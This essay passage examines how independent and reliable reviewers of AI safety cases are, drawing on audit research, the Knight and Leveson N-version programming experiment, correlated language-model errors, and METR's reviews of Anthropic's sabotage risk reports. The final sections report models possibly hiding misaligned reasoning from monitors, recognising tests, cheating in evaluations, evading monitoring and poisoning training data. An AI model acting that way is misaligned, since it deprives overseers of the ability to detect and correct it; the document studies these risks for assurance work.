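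Investors who pay for ratings have preferences too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which the client's position biased participants' ratings, but less when the rated company had sophisticated investors. An AI reviewer paid by insurers, governments or philanthropists would also have a client with a stake in the result. Adding a second rater may help more than finding a perfectly neutral one. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones started covering the same companies.

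### Fees in financial auditing

Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, but research on those fees has found weaker evidence that payment biases auditors than the Gujarat trial did. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) studied American companies in financial distress. An auditor who doubts that such a company will survive the next year is supposed to say so publicly, which clients don't want. Auditors who earned large consulting fees from a client were no less likely to issue this warning, and the size of the audit fee made no difference. DeFond and colleagues suggest that auditors have more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than from losing a client.

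In the same year, however, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies that paid their auditors more for consulting showed more signs of manipulating their profits, though others disputed how they had measured this. Even the null result does not show that it is harmless for companies to pay their own auditors. All the auditors studied were paid this way, so the studies compare larger fees with smaller ones and cannot show how an auditor with no such tie would have behaved. They do make it less surprising that a conflict of interest can be very damaging in one market but harmless in another. A big accounting firm has a valuable reputation and can be sued for a great deal of money, whereas a small audit firm in Gujarat was selling reports to the plants it audited, and the regulator barely read them.

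It isn't clear which of these an AI evaluator resembles. Evaluators depend on their reputation, but if nobody ever learns that a favourable verdict was wrong, a careless evaluator's reputation won't suffer.

### Disclosing a tie instead of removing it

Removing a conflict of interest is expensive, so institutions often disclose it instead and leave readers to make allowances. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested this approach in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Advisers who gained from high estimates exaggerated more when participants were told about the incentive than when it stayed secret. Participants discounted the advice, but not by enough, and ended up worse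 off than without the disclosure.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Professional investors seem to handle conflicted advice better than experiment participants estimating the value of coins. Badoer, Demiroglu and James, in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found that investors demand higher interest when an issuer-paid rating is more favorable than an investor-paid one. But those investors have a second rating for comparison, and the reader of an AI safety review usually has no second review.

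A different hope is that disclosure will make expert reviewers look harder. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda written partly by staff of the policy institute RAND, relies on this. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and could gain business if others adopt the recommendations. RAND gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure statement, explaining that, according to research, such information "sharpens their scrutiny of methodology and conclusions". The statement does not cite the research.

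The most direct test of the claim found no such effect. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (Leslie John, George Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* covering nearly 1,500 manuscripts. Reviewers who saw the authors' disclosures before writing their reviews gave almost the same quality ratings as reviewers who did not.

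The claim has some support from a different setting. Kesselheim and colleagues reported in 2012 that doctors who read summaries of invented drug trials thought less of the methods when they learned that industry had funded the trials. But those doctors were not reviewing real manuscripts, and thinking less of a study is different from examining it more closely. RAND's sentence is too confident on the present evidence. Its review process included other safeguards that may matter more. The reviewers had no financial interest in the organisations affected, and RAND asked them specifically whether the method could have favoured the authors with conflicts. John and colleagues did not test such a specific question.

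### How much a pass should reassure

Independence matters to someone relying on a safety case only if it changes how often the reviewer is right. Suppose that, before review, a case has a 20 per cent chance of being unsound. Suppose also that all reviewers pass 95 per cent of sound cases, but careful reviewers pass 30 per cent of unsound cases and lax ones pass 80 per cent. The table shows what happens to 1,000 such cases with each kind of reviewer.

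| | Careful reviewers | Lax reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cases that pass, out of 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Unsound cases that pass, out of 200 | 60 | 160 |
| Chance that a case is unsound after a pass | 60 / 820 = 7% | 160 / 920 = 17% |
| Chance that a case is unsound after a fail | 140 / 180 = 78% | 40 / 80 = 50% |

A pass from a careful reviewer cuts the board's doubt from 20 per cent to about 7, while a pass from a lax one cuts it only to about 17. The lax reviewer's pass may do harm if the board trusts it as much as the careful reviewer's.

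By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is unsound after a pass are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the pass rate for unsound cases to the pass rate for sound ones. Being strict is therefore not enough. If a strict reviewer passed 30 per cent of unsound cases and only 36 per cent of sound ones, the probability that a passed case was unsound would still be about 17 per cent. It therefore matters whether S&P's lower ratings before 1974 were also more accurate.

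The Gujarat figures allow a rough version of the same calculation with real data. Under the old rules, 44 per cent of readings were actually over the limit and auditors passed about two-thirds of those, so a reading reported as compliant still had about a 34 per cent chance of being a violation. Under the new rules, about 38 per cent were over the limit and auditors passed roughly one in seven of those, which reduced the chance to about 8 per cent. The calculation assumes that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, and ignores ordinary changes in pollution between the two visits.

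Duflo and colleagues could report these rates because the colleges had gone back and measured the pollution. Nobody has comparable rates for the reviewers of AI safety cases, though researchers could estimate them by planting known errors in a case and counting how many the reviewers find.

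## Separate teams that make the same mistakes: the Knight and Leveson experiment

Better incentives can't make a reviewer notice a flaw that she and the developer are both inclined to overlook. Working separately may also help less than people expect. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program separately. The programs were very reliable, but two or more of them failed on the same input about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent.

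Knight and Leveson studied N-version programming rather than reviewers. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and a voting routine takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Engineers were already relying on similar reasoning. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two for signalling around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. Some people argued that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would need to be, and one proposal was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. All of this depended on the versions failing independently. Knight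 and Leveson wrote in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) that nobody had properly tested that assumption.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of the programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson rewrote a specification from an earlier experiment because that experiment had exposed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions only by email, to avoid giving accidental hints in conversation. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have led the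 students to remove the same faults from all of them.

In the summer of 1984 the researchers ran every program on a million randomly generated inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already been tested several million times. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would correspond to about twenty years of real use.

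Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed.

| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | about 126 |
| 3 | 343 | about 0.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 361 | fewer than 0.01 |

The expected numbers follow from the failure rate of each program, which Knight and Leveson published. In their statistical test, the total of 1,255 was 100.5 standard deviations above the expected total. Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

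Using several versions still made failures much rarer. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a vote among three programs failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to add the extra versions but would have greatly overestimated the system's safety.

### Where the shared mistakes came from

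In the preliminary analysis, every common fault affected programs from both universities, which are about 3,000 miles apart. This suggests that the faults did not come from bad habits students picked up from the same lecturers. Experience did not prevent common faults either. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and his or her program shared several faults with others.

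Roughly half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, each program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification.

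Programs that shared a fault often failed on different inputs. The mistake with cosines caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Programs also often failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines this mismatch between shared faults and joint failures. Two reviewers can likewise overlook the same flaw for different reasons. One may never have thought of an attack, while the other may have thought of it but wrongly assumed that someone had tested it.

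### The critics and the 1990 reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for several years. Their main claim was that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered their critics point by point, and somewhat angrily, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

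Avizienis had written that the results measured only a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, though they conceded that one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. They replied that the programmers had already done their own testing, and that the 200 tests served only to keep hopeless programs out of the experiment. More testing might not have changed much, since a separate study of eight programs by Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that made programs fail together. Testers may well forget the same cases as programmers.

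The critics also said their own results were different. A UCLA experiment with six programs had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. But this figure counts faults, whereas independence concerns failures, and Knight and Leveson could find no test of independence in the published papers. They also argued that the UCLA programs had little chance to differ. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and data structures, while Knight and Leveson's was six pages long and described only what the program had to do. The UCLA team had looked for faults partly by comparing the programs with one another, which can't reveal a fault that all of them share.

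The replication is more persuasive than Knight and Leveson's reply, because they were defending their own experiment. A group led by Dave Eckhardt of NASA, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, analysed 20 programs from four universities. The programs were written by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and the group ran them on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the resulting paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

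The critics may still have been right that a better process would reduce joint failures, since neither side had compared two processes on the same problem. All the experiments used students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other applications. They argued that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming that the versions fail independently, but they never claimed that the technique was useless.

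### Why people who never meet can fail together

Many of the programmers named the same parts of the problem as the hardest. Shared difficulty alone is enough to make separately written programs fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the mathematics for programs and inputs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, and the same argument applies to reviewers and the flaws they look for.

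Let the difficulty of a flaw, θ, be the share of reviewers of a certain kind who would miss it. Let p be the average difficulty of all the flaws, which is also the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a randomly chosen flaw. Suppose we choose two reviewers of this kind at random and have them work separately.

1. For any one flaw, each reviewer misses it with probability θ. They have no contact, so both miss it with probability θ × θ, or θ².
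2. Across all the flaws, the chance that both miss is therefore the average of θ².
3. The variance of θ is the average of θ² minus the square of its average, p². Rearranging gives:

   chance that both miss = p² + variance of θ

If the reviewers' errors were independent, the chance that both miss a flaw would be p². Variance can't be negative, so two reviewers from the same pool can't do better than that on average, and they match it only if every flaw is equally hard. This holds even if the reviewers share no information, have different employers and are unbiased.

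Some inputs in the Knight and Leveson experiment were much harder than others. More than 98 per cent of inputs caused no failures in any program, but two inputs each caused eight of the 27 programs to fail.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Each flaw has a separate difficulty for each kind of reviewer, θ₁ and θ₂, with averages p₁ and p₂. The chance that both miss a flaw is the average of θ₁ × θ₂, which equals p₁p₂ plus the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂. The covariance is positive if flaws that are hard for one kind of reviewer tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and the two are then less likely to miss the same flaw than if their misses were independent.

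*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats a negative covariance as the less likely case, but adds that the Eckhardt and Lee result is the worst that can happen. This makes sense when difficulty varies by the same amount for both kinds of reviewer, because the covariance cannot then exceed the variance. A different method may therefore bring only a small improvement, but it shouldn't do harm as long as the second reviewer is just as competent.

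### What this does to a second review

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30 per cent of the flaws in a safety case. The number of flaws both miss depends on which flaws each reviewer finds hard to spot.

| Which flaws are hard | Calculation | Both miss | Chance that the second reviewer misses a flaw the first one missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 0.30 × 0.30 | 9% | 30% |
| Both reviewers miss half the flaws 5% of the time and the other half 55% | (0.05² + 0.55²) / 2 | 15.25% | 51% |
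| As above, but the second reviewer's hard flaws are the first one's easy ones | 0.05 × 0.55 | 2.75% | 9% |

In the middle row, each difficulty lies 0.25 from the average, so the variance is 0.25², or 0.0625. Adding this to 0.09 gives 0.1525. In the bottom row, the covariance is −0.0625, and adding it to 0.09 gives 0.0275.

All of these reviewers are equally good individually, so a board that looked only at their separate track records could not tell the three cases apart. Yet the second pair misses more than five times as many flaws as the third. In the middle row, it would take five similar reviewers to cut the share of flaws that everyone misses to 2.5 per cent, about what two complementary reviewers achieve.

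The last column matters for outside review because the developer's staff normally examine a safety case first and fix the flaws they find. The flaws that remain are disproportionately ones that people who think like the staff find hard to spot. An outside reviewer who thinks like them and misses 30 per cent of flaws in general would then miss about half of those that remain. Knight and Leveson considered a similar explanation for their own results, suggesting that compilers and testing may have caught the one-off mistakes and left the shared ones.

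### Language models that make the same mistakes

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting again with writing many versions of a program, now that language models can do so at little cost. A company could just as easily ask ten models to review a safety case. Those reviews would provide less assurance than ten independent ones if the models tended to miss the same problems, and several groups have measured how similar different models' errors are.

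Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the Stanford leaderboard (71 models, 14,042 questions), this happened 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard (349 models, 12,032 questions), the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. In a third test, 20 models' ratings of job applicants also deviated from human ratings in similar ways.

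Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Someone who chose these two models to have two suppliers would have gained almost nothing.

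These figures measure how often two models gave the same answer to questions they both got wrong, so they don't estimate the Eckhardt and Lee quantity, which is how often both are wrong in the first place. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agreement has an innocent explanation, because some wrong answers are nearly right and good models will prefer them. An error in the answer key could also produce agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong, and on some of them every model chose the same answer. Some of the 160 may be hard questions, but others may have a faulty key.

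Shared errors also affect how models judge each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. They measured similarity on a scale where 0 means two models agree only as much as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation was legitimate, because models that resemble a good judge also tend to be accurate. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

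In one case a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. A developer who used one model to check another could overrate it in the same way without meaning to favour it, because a judge that makes the same error as the model it is marking will mark that error as correct.

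Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They checked whether this was because strong models get only hard questions wrong, but similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. They do not claim to have shown that similarity causes favourable marks, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse. The models in both papers date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since replaced most of them.

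More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result: models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. This comparison slightly favours the single model, because nobody can tell which model is best until the answers are marked. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but 15 people guessing independently among four options would include at least one right answer nearly 99 per cent of the time. The paper is therefore too generous in taking the 98.4 per cent figure as a sign that the group collectively knows the answer.

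### Models reviewing real assurance cases

Yu and colleagues tested models on a task closer to safety case review than exam questions are. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed four assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases and similar arguments about security or other properties. The cases came from medicine, driving and computing. Each model applied four criteria to each case under three styles of instruction, with five runs of each combination, which produced 960 reviews.

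Some of the comments were useful. In the safety case for a painkiller pump, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that nothing supported the claim that the designers had dealt with the risk of an overdose, and suggested suitable evidence. But the models also commented on parts of the argument that did not exist, and sometimes failed to list all the duplicated labels as instructed. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the reviews.

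The models gave similar average grades, between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 5 is worthless, but on individual cases they agreed little more than chance would predict. Yu and colleagues measured this agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and got values from −0.16 to 0.15.

Low agreement on grades is not evidence that the models make independent errors, so it does not ease the concern, raised by the exam results, that models agree too much. Fleiss' kappa treats a 2 and a 3 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5, so small random differences among middling grades can push it towards zero. Two models could also give different grades while overlooking the same missing evidence. Checking for this would require a list of the flaws in each case, which Yu and colleagues did not have. They relied on human ratings of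 how informative, coherent and useful the reviews were, and one person did all the final rating.

### From programs to reviewers

The mathematics applies unchanged to safety-case review, provided that each reviewer either finds or misses each flaw and does not see the other's findings first. The size of the effect does not carry over, because the tenfold excess of joint failures comes from one radar program, and nobody has measured the variance or covariance for people reviewing AI safety cases. A programmer also has to get every part of a program right, whereas a reviewer has to think of a question that the developer did not ask, so the experiment tells us about reviewers only by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable to me for gaps in understanding, because a reviewer who doesn't know about a type of failure can't ask about it.

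Reviewers of frontier AI who share methods, training or funders could easily make the same mistakes as each other, as the students in Virginia and Irvine did. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for ways in which supposedly separate parts could fail together, and then change the design. In the chatbot example, a board could ask one reviewer to rerun the developer's tests with stronger prompts. It could ask another, who hasn't seen the developer's list of red lines, to work out how someone might use the model to cause mass deaths. The second reviewer would be more likely to notice a task that the list leaves out.

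Reviewers also have an advantage over redundant programs because they can explain the flaws they find. Other people can then check whether a flaw is real, which is often much easier than finding it. A voting routine has no way to identify the correct program, so it has to follow the majority, and a correct program is outvoted if two others make the same mistake. Only one reviewer needs to catch a flaw, as long as the board reads each reviewer's findings separately and doesn't decide by counting favourable verdicts.

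## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025 Anthropic published a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4, together with two reviews, one by a team of its own employees and one by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's risk assessments in the spring of 2026. All three times, it agreed that the risk was very low but found weaknesses in the argument. Anthropic answered many of the objections by rewriting its reports, and one of METR's questions seems to have sped up a change in how the company trains its models.

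Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that Anthropic had met a target fixed in advance. Anthropic's safety rules required such an argument only for models more capable than Opus 4, but the company produced the report partly to practise writing one and working with reviewers.

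### The claims and the severity scale

"Sabotage" here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) considered nine ways Opus 4 might do this, such as hiding a back door in code or poisoning the data that will train its successors. The company relied on three general claims: Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations.

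METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's argument about models that could automate research.

| | Pilot report | Opus 4.6 report | Automated research section |
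|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 is very low but not negligible | The same for Opus 4.6 | The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field is very low |
| Duration | 20 August to 28 October 2025, about ten weeks | 11 February to 4 March 2026, three weeks | 6 March to 27 April 2026, over seven weeks |
| Non-public access | Unredacted report, sample test data, internal evidence on capabilities, a draft of the internal review, staff | Unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, written answers | A supplement with the staff survey's questions, monitoring results and an internal review |
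| Questions | A checklist, follow-ups in five areas, one employee interview | More than two dozen requests for information | Correspondence about the survey and other evidence |
| Open issues at first | 6 significant, 17 minor | 8 significant, 15 minor | 5 significant, 4 minor |
| Open issues at the end | 3 significant, 9 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |
| Verdict | Agrees | Agrees, but is uncertain about one of four supporting claims | Agrees, but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate |

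METR reported the totals for the pilot, and the 2026 totals are counts of the issues it listed. METR calls an issue minor if it is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, significant if it creates real uncertainty about some claim but doesn't change the main conclusion, and critical if it would probably affect the main conclusion.

METR found no critical issues in any of the three documents, but in the last review it said it would probably have rated some issues as critical without evidence from outside the document. A gap that METR rates as significant could therefore be critical for a reader who has only Anthropic's report.

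### A question about training

Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic uses automated monitors to check that text for signs of bad intentions. This monitoring works only if the model writes down what drives its behaviour. If training penalises reasoning that mentions a harmful plan, the model may learn to leave the plan out of the text and still act on it, and innocent-looking reasoning would then be much weaker evidence that the model has no such plan.

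METR asked about this in an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that the reviewer needs but cannot easily test from outside. For each assumption, Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm it and briefly explain its answer. The list included these:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way meant to silently reduce a dangerous ability.
- The model had no surprising features unknown to METR, such as a notepad shared between many copies.
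- Training had not directly penalised the model for written reasoning about deception, cheating or other misbehaviour.
- At no stage of training had anyone seen the model do badly in tests on purpose.
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic's own staff had seen.

Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the model's written reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In the published version, Anthropic concedes that training probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. It blames "internal miscommunications" that it says became clear only in response to METR's questions.

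This is the clearest example in the three reviews of an outsider making a difference, but METR's independence may not have been the reason. Anthropic's staff found the facts after METR pressed them, and an internal reviewer could have asked the same question. METR's position as an outside reviewer may still have helped. It had used a similar checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5, so it arrived with questions that didn't come from Anthropic's account. An outsider also has to ask how a company trained its model, which an employee may think he already knows.

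Anthropic changed its training as well as its report. It had no strict policy against this kind of pressure, but moved away from using it in its next models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic credits METR with helping to accelerate some of the changes, which suggests it might have made them later without METR.

### Where METR still disagreed with the pilot

The correction left the argument about hidden reasoning unresolved. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could conceal bad motives only by working out a strategy without writing anything down, and that this was very unlikely. METR replied that the model might not need a strategy, because training could make it disinclined to mention misaligned goals, and it would then show very little sign of having them.

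METR also worried that the model might recognise Anthropic's behavioural tests and behave better in them than in real use. In one automated audit, Anthropic found clear written signs that the model recognised a test in about 5 per cent of conversations, and saw little change in behaviour when they appeared. METR thought Opus 4 might learn to recognise tests without reasoning about it, in which case counting written signs would miss the problem.

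METR also complained that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. A current model could conceivably do either if Anthropic took no precautions.

METR still rated these three issues significant at the end. The fall from 23 open issues to 12 is a net figure. METR added some new issues during the review, so it may have dropped more than 11. Anthropic resolved some issues by rewriting the report and others by explaining something to METR, so the figure is not a count of corrected errors. METR accepted the overall conclusion despite the remaining issues because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

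### The Opus 4.6 report

Opus 4.6 was more capable, and METR found more significant issues in Anthropic's report on it. METR's main objection was again that the model might recognise tests, which would make good behaviour in them less reassuring. It also pointed to misbehaviour found elsewhere, including in its own measurements of the models' abilities. In those, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked both models in the same way.

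METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and the report contained few predictions that a test could prove wrong.

Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR marked itself "uncertain" about that claim but still agreed that the overall risk was very low. It wrote that it would have been less sure without evidence from outside the report, namely that people had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

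This evidence is reasonable, but it is available only after a launch. Anthropic had planned to publish the report shortly after releasing the model, so METR was judging a system that people could already use. A company that wanted an outside verdict before launch could not offer its reviewer the same reassurance.

METR (2026) published reviews of both the report it first received and a revised draft dated 3 March, so readers can compare the two. METR dropped two significant and six minor issues from the second review. Most of these concerned missing steps in the reasoning. For example, Anthropic had conflated the claim that somebody would notice a large spread of misaligned behaviour between copies of the model with the claim that an unnoticed spread would not be catastrophic. Anthropic could resolve an issue like that by rewriting a paragraph.

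Most of the remaining significant issues would take new research to resolve. For instance, METR wanted to know how well the model could reason in secret if researchers trained it intensively to do so. METR's own preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring when it did not write out its reasoning.

METR had raised some of these problems in the pilot, when it warned that the model might recognise tests and recommended developing ways to establish an upper bound on the abilities of stronger models. Four months later, these two issues were its major objections. Anthropic had also left out a condition it had stated in the pilot, that no other major developer uses a Claude model at scale. METR asked Anthropic to restore the condition, but the revised draft still lacked it. METR's comments improved the text of a report within weeks but had less visible effect on the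 evidence behind the next report.

### Answers that readers cannot see

In its first review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR marked three issues as resolved and downgraded another from significant to minor because of private correspondence with Anthropic. The downgraded issue concerned Anthropic's search of its training tasks for any that might reward the model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR privately that the search had failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand.

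METR passed that explanation on to its readers, but it did not do so in another case. It had asked why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic gave METR "some information" about the cause, and METR withdrew the issue without saying what the information was.

Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work. In another private answer, it told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the company had reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

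Anthropic's revised draft included one of the three answers that had led METR to withdraw an issue. Readers can't examine the evidence behind the other two, so they have to trust METR's judgment of it. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave each piece of evidence out of the report. Anthropic may have had good reasons for confidentiality, but readers can't tell whether METR withdrew an issue because the answer was good or because METR was too trusting.

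### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

In the section on automated research, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to do all the work needed for research in important fields. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy to be useful, so it relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it, and Anthropic reported that nobody thought it could.

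Five of the 16 had originally given less reassuring answers. Three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic messaged these five to ask what they meant, but did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied a low risk. METR saw summaries of the exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It still objected that people may give safer answers in a conversation with their employer than in a survey.

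A bigger problem was that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 per cent. The result would have looked the same if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any figure. Its own randomised trials on software developers also led it to doubt that people accurately judge how AI affects their work.

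METR then found that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so Anthropic could not truthfully report that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR had made the same mistake in its March review, writing that all five changed their answers to negative ones, because it got that information from Anthropic. It learned otherwise only through later correspondence with the company. QinetiQ had similarly relied on BAE's account of the Nimrod, but unlike METR, it did not go back and ask.

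METR's other objections were to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for dangerous research in other fields, but did not explicitly argue that AI research would be automated first. It also focused on full automation, though METR pointed out that progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the research direction.

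METR judged the evidence inadequate to support Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed with the conclusion anyway, partly because of its own evaluations and partly because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) advises readers to use its original review, which mentions the miscount. The updated version omits the miscount because METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

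### What the reviews changed

Most of the changes were to Anthropic's arguments. The table sorts them by the four levels at which a review can have effects.

| Change | Level | METR's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: open issues fell from 23 to 12 | Argument | METR raised them, but the internal reviewers may have raised some of the same ones |
| Pilot: Anthropic corrected its statement about training pressure and revised sections of the report | Argument | Anthropic credits METR's questions |
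| Anthropic moved away from such pressure in newer models | Decision | Anthropic says METR helped accelerate some changes |
| Opus 4.6: METR dropped eight issues after revisions | Argument | Anthropic revised the draft in response to METR |
| Opus 4.6: METR went from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Verdict on one supporting claim | METR changed its mind after Anthropic's revisions |
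| Opus 4.6: private answers closed three issues and softened a fourth | Verdict on single points | METR asked the questions |
| Automated research: METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result | Argument | METR identified the miscount |

No headline verdict changed, and no launch depended on these reviews because the models were already public. Nobody has shown that the reviews prevented harm, although the change in training might prevent some if it helps a monitor catch a dangerous model later.

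METR's agreement with all three conclusions is weak evidence that it is a good reviewer, since few people expected it to disagree. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, an outside commentary, describes the pilot's conclusion as not very surprising. Suppose a claim like this has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong before the review. Using the pass rates from the earlier example, a careful reviewer's pass would lower that to about 0.6 per cent and a lax reviewer's to about 1.7 per cent. Three favourable verdicts would not show which kind of reviewer gave them. METR's long lists of specific objections are much better evidence that it closely read what it reviewed, which QinetiQ did not do.

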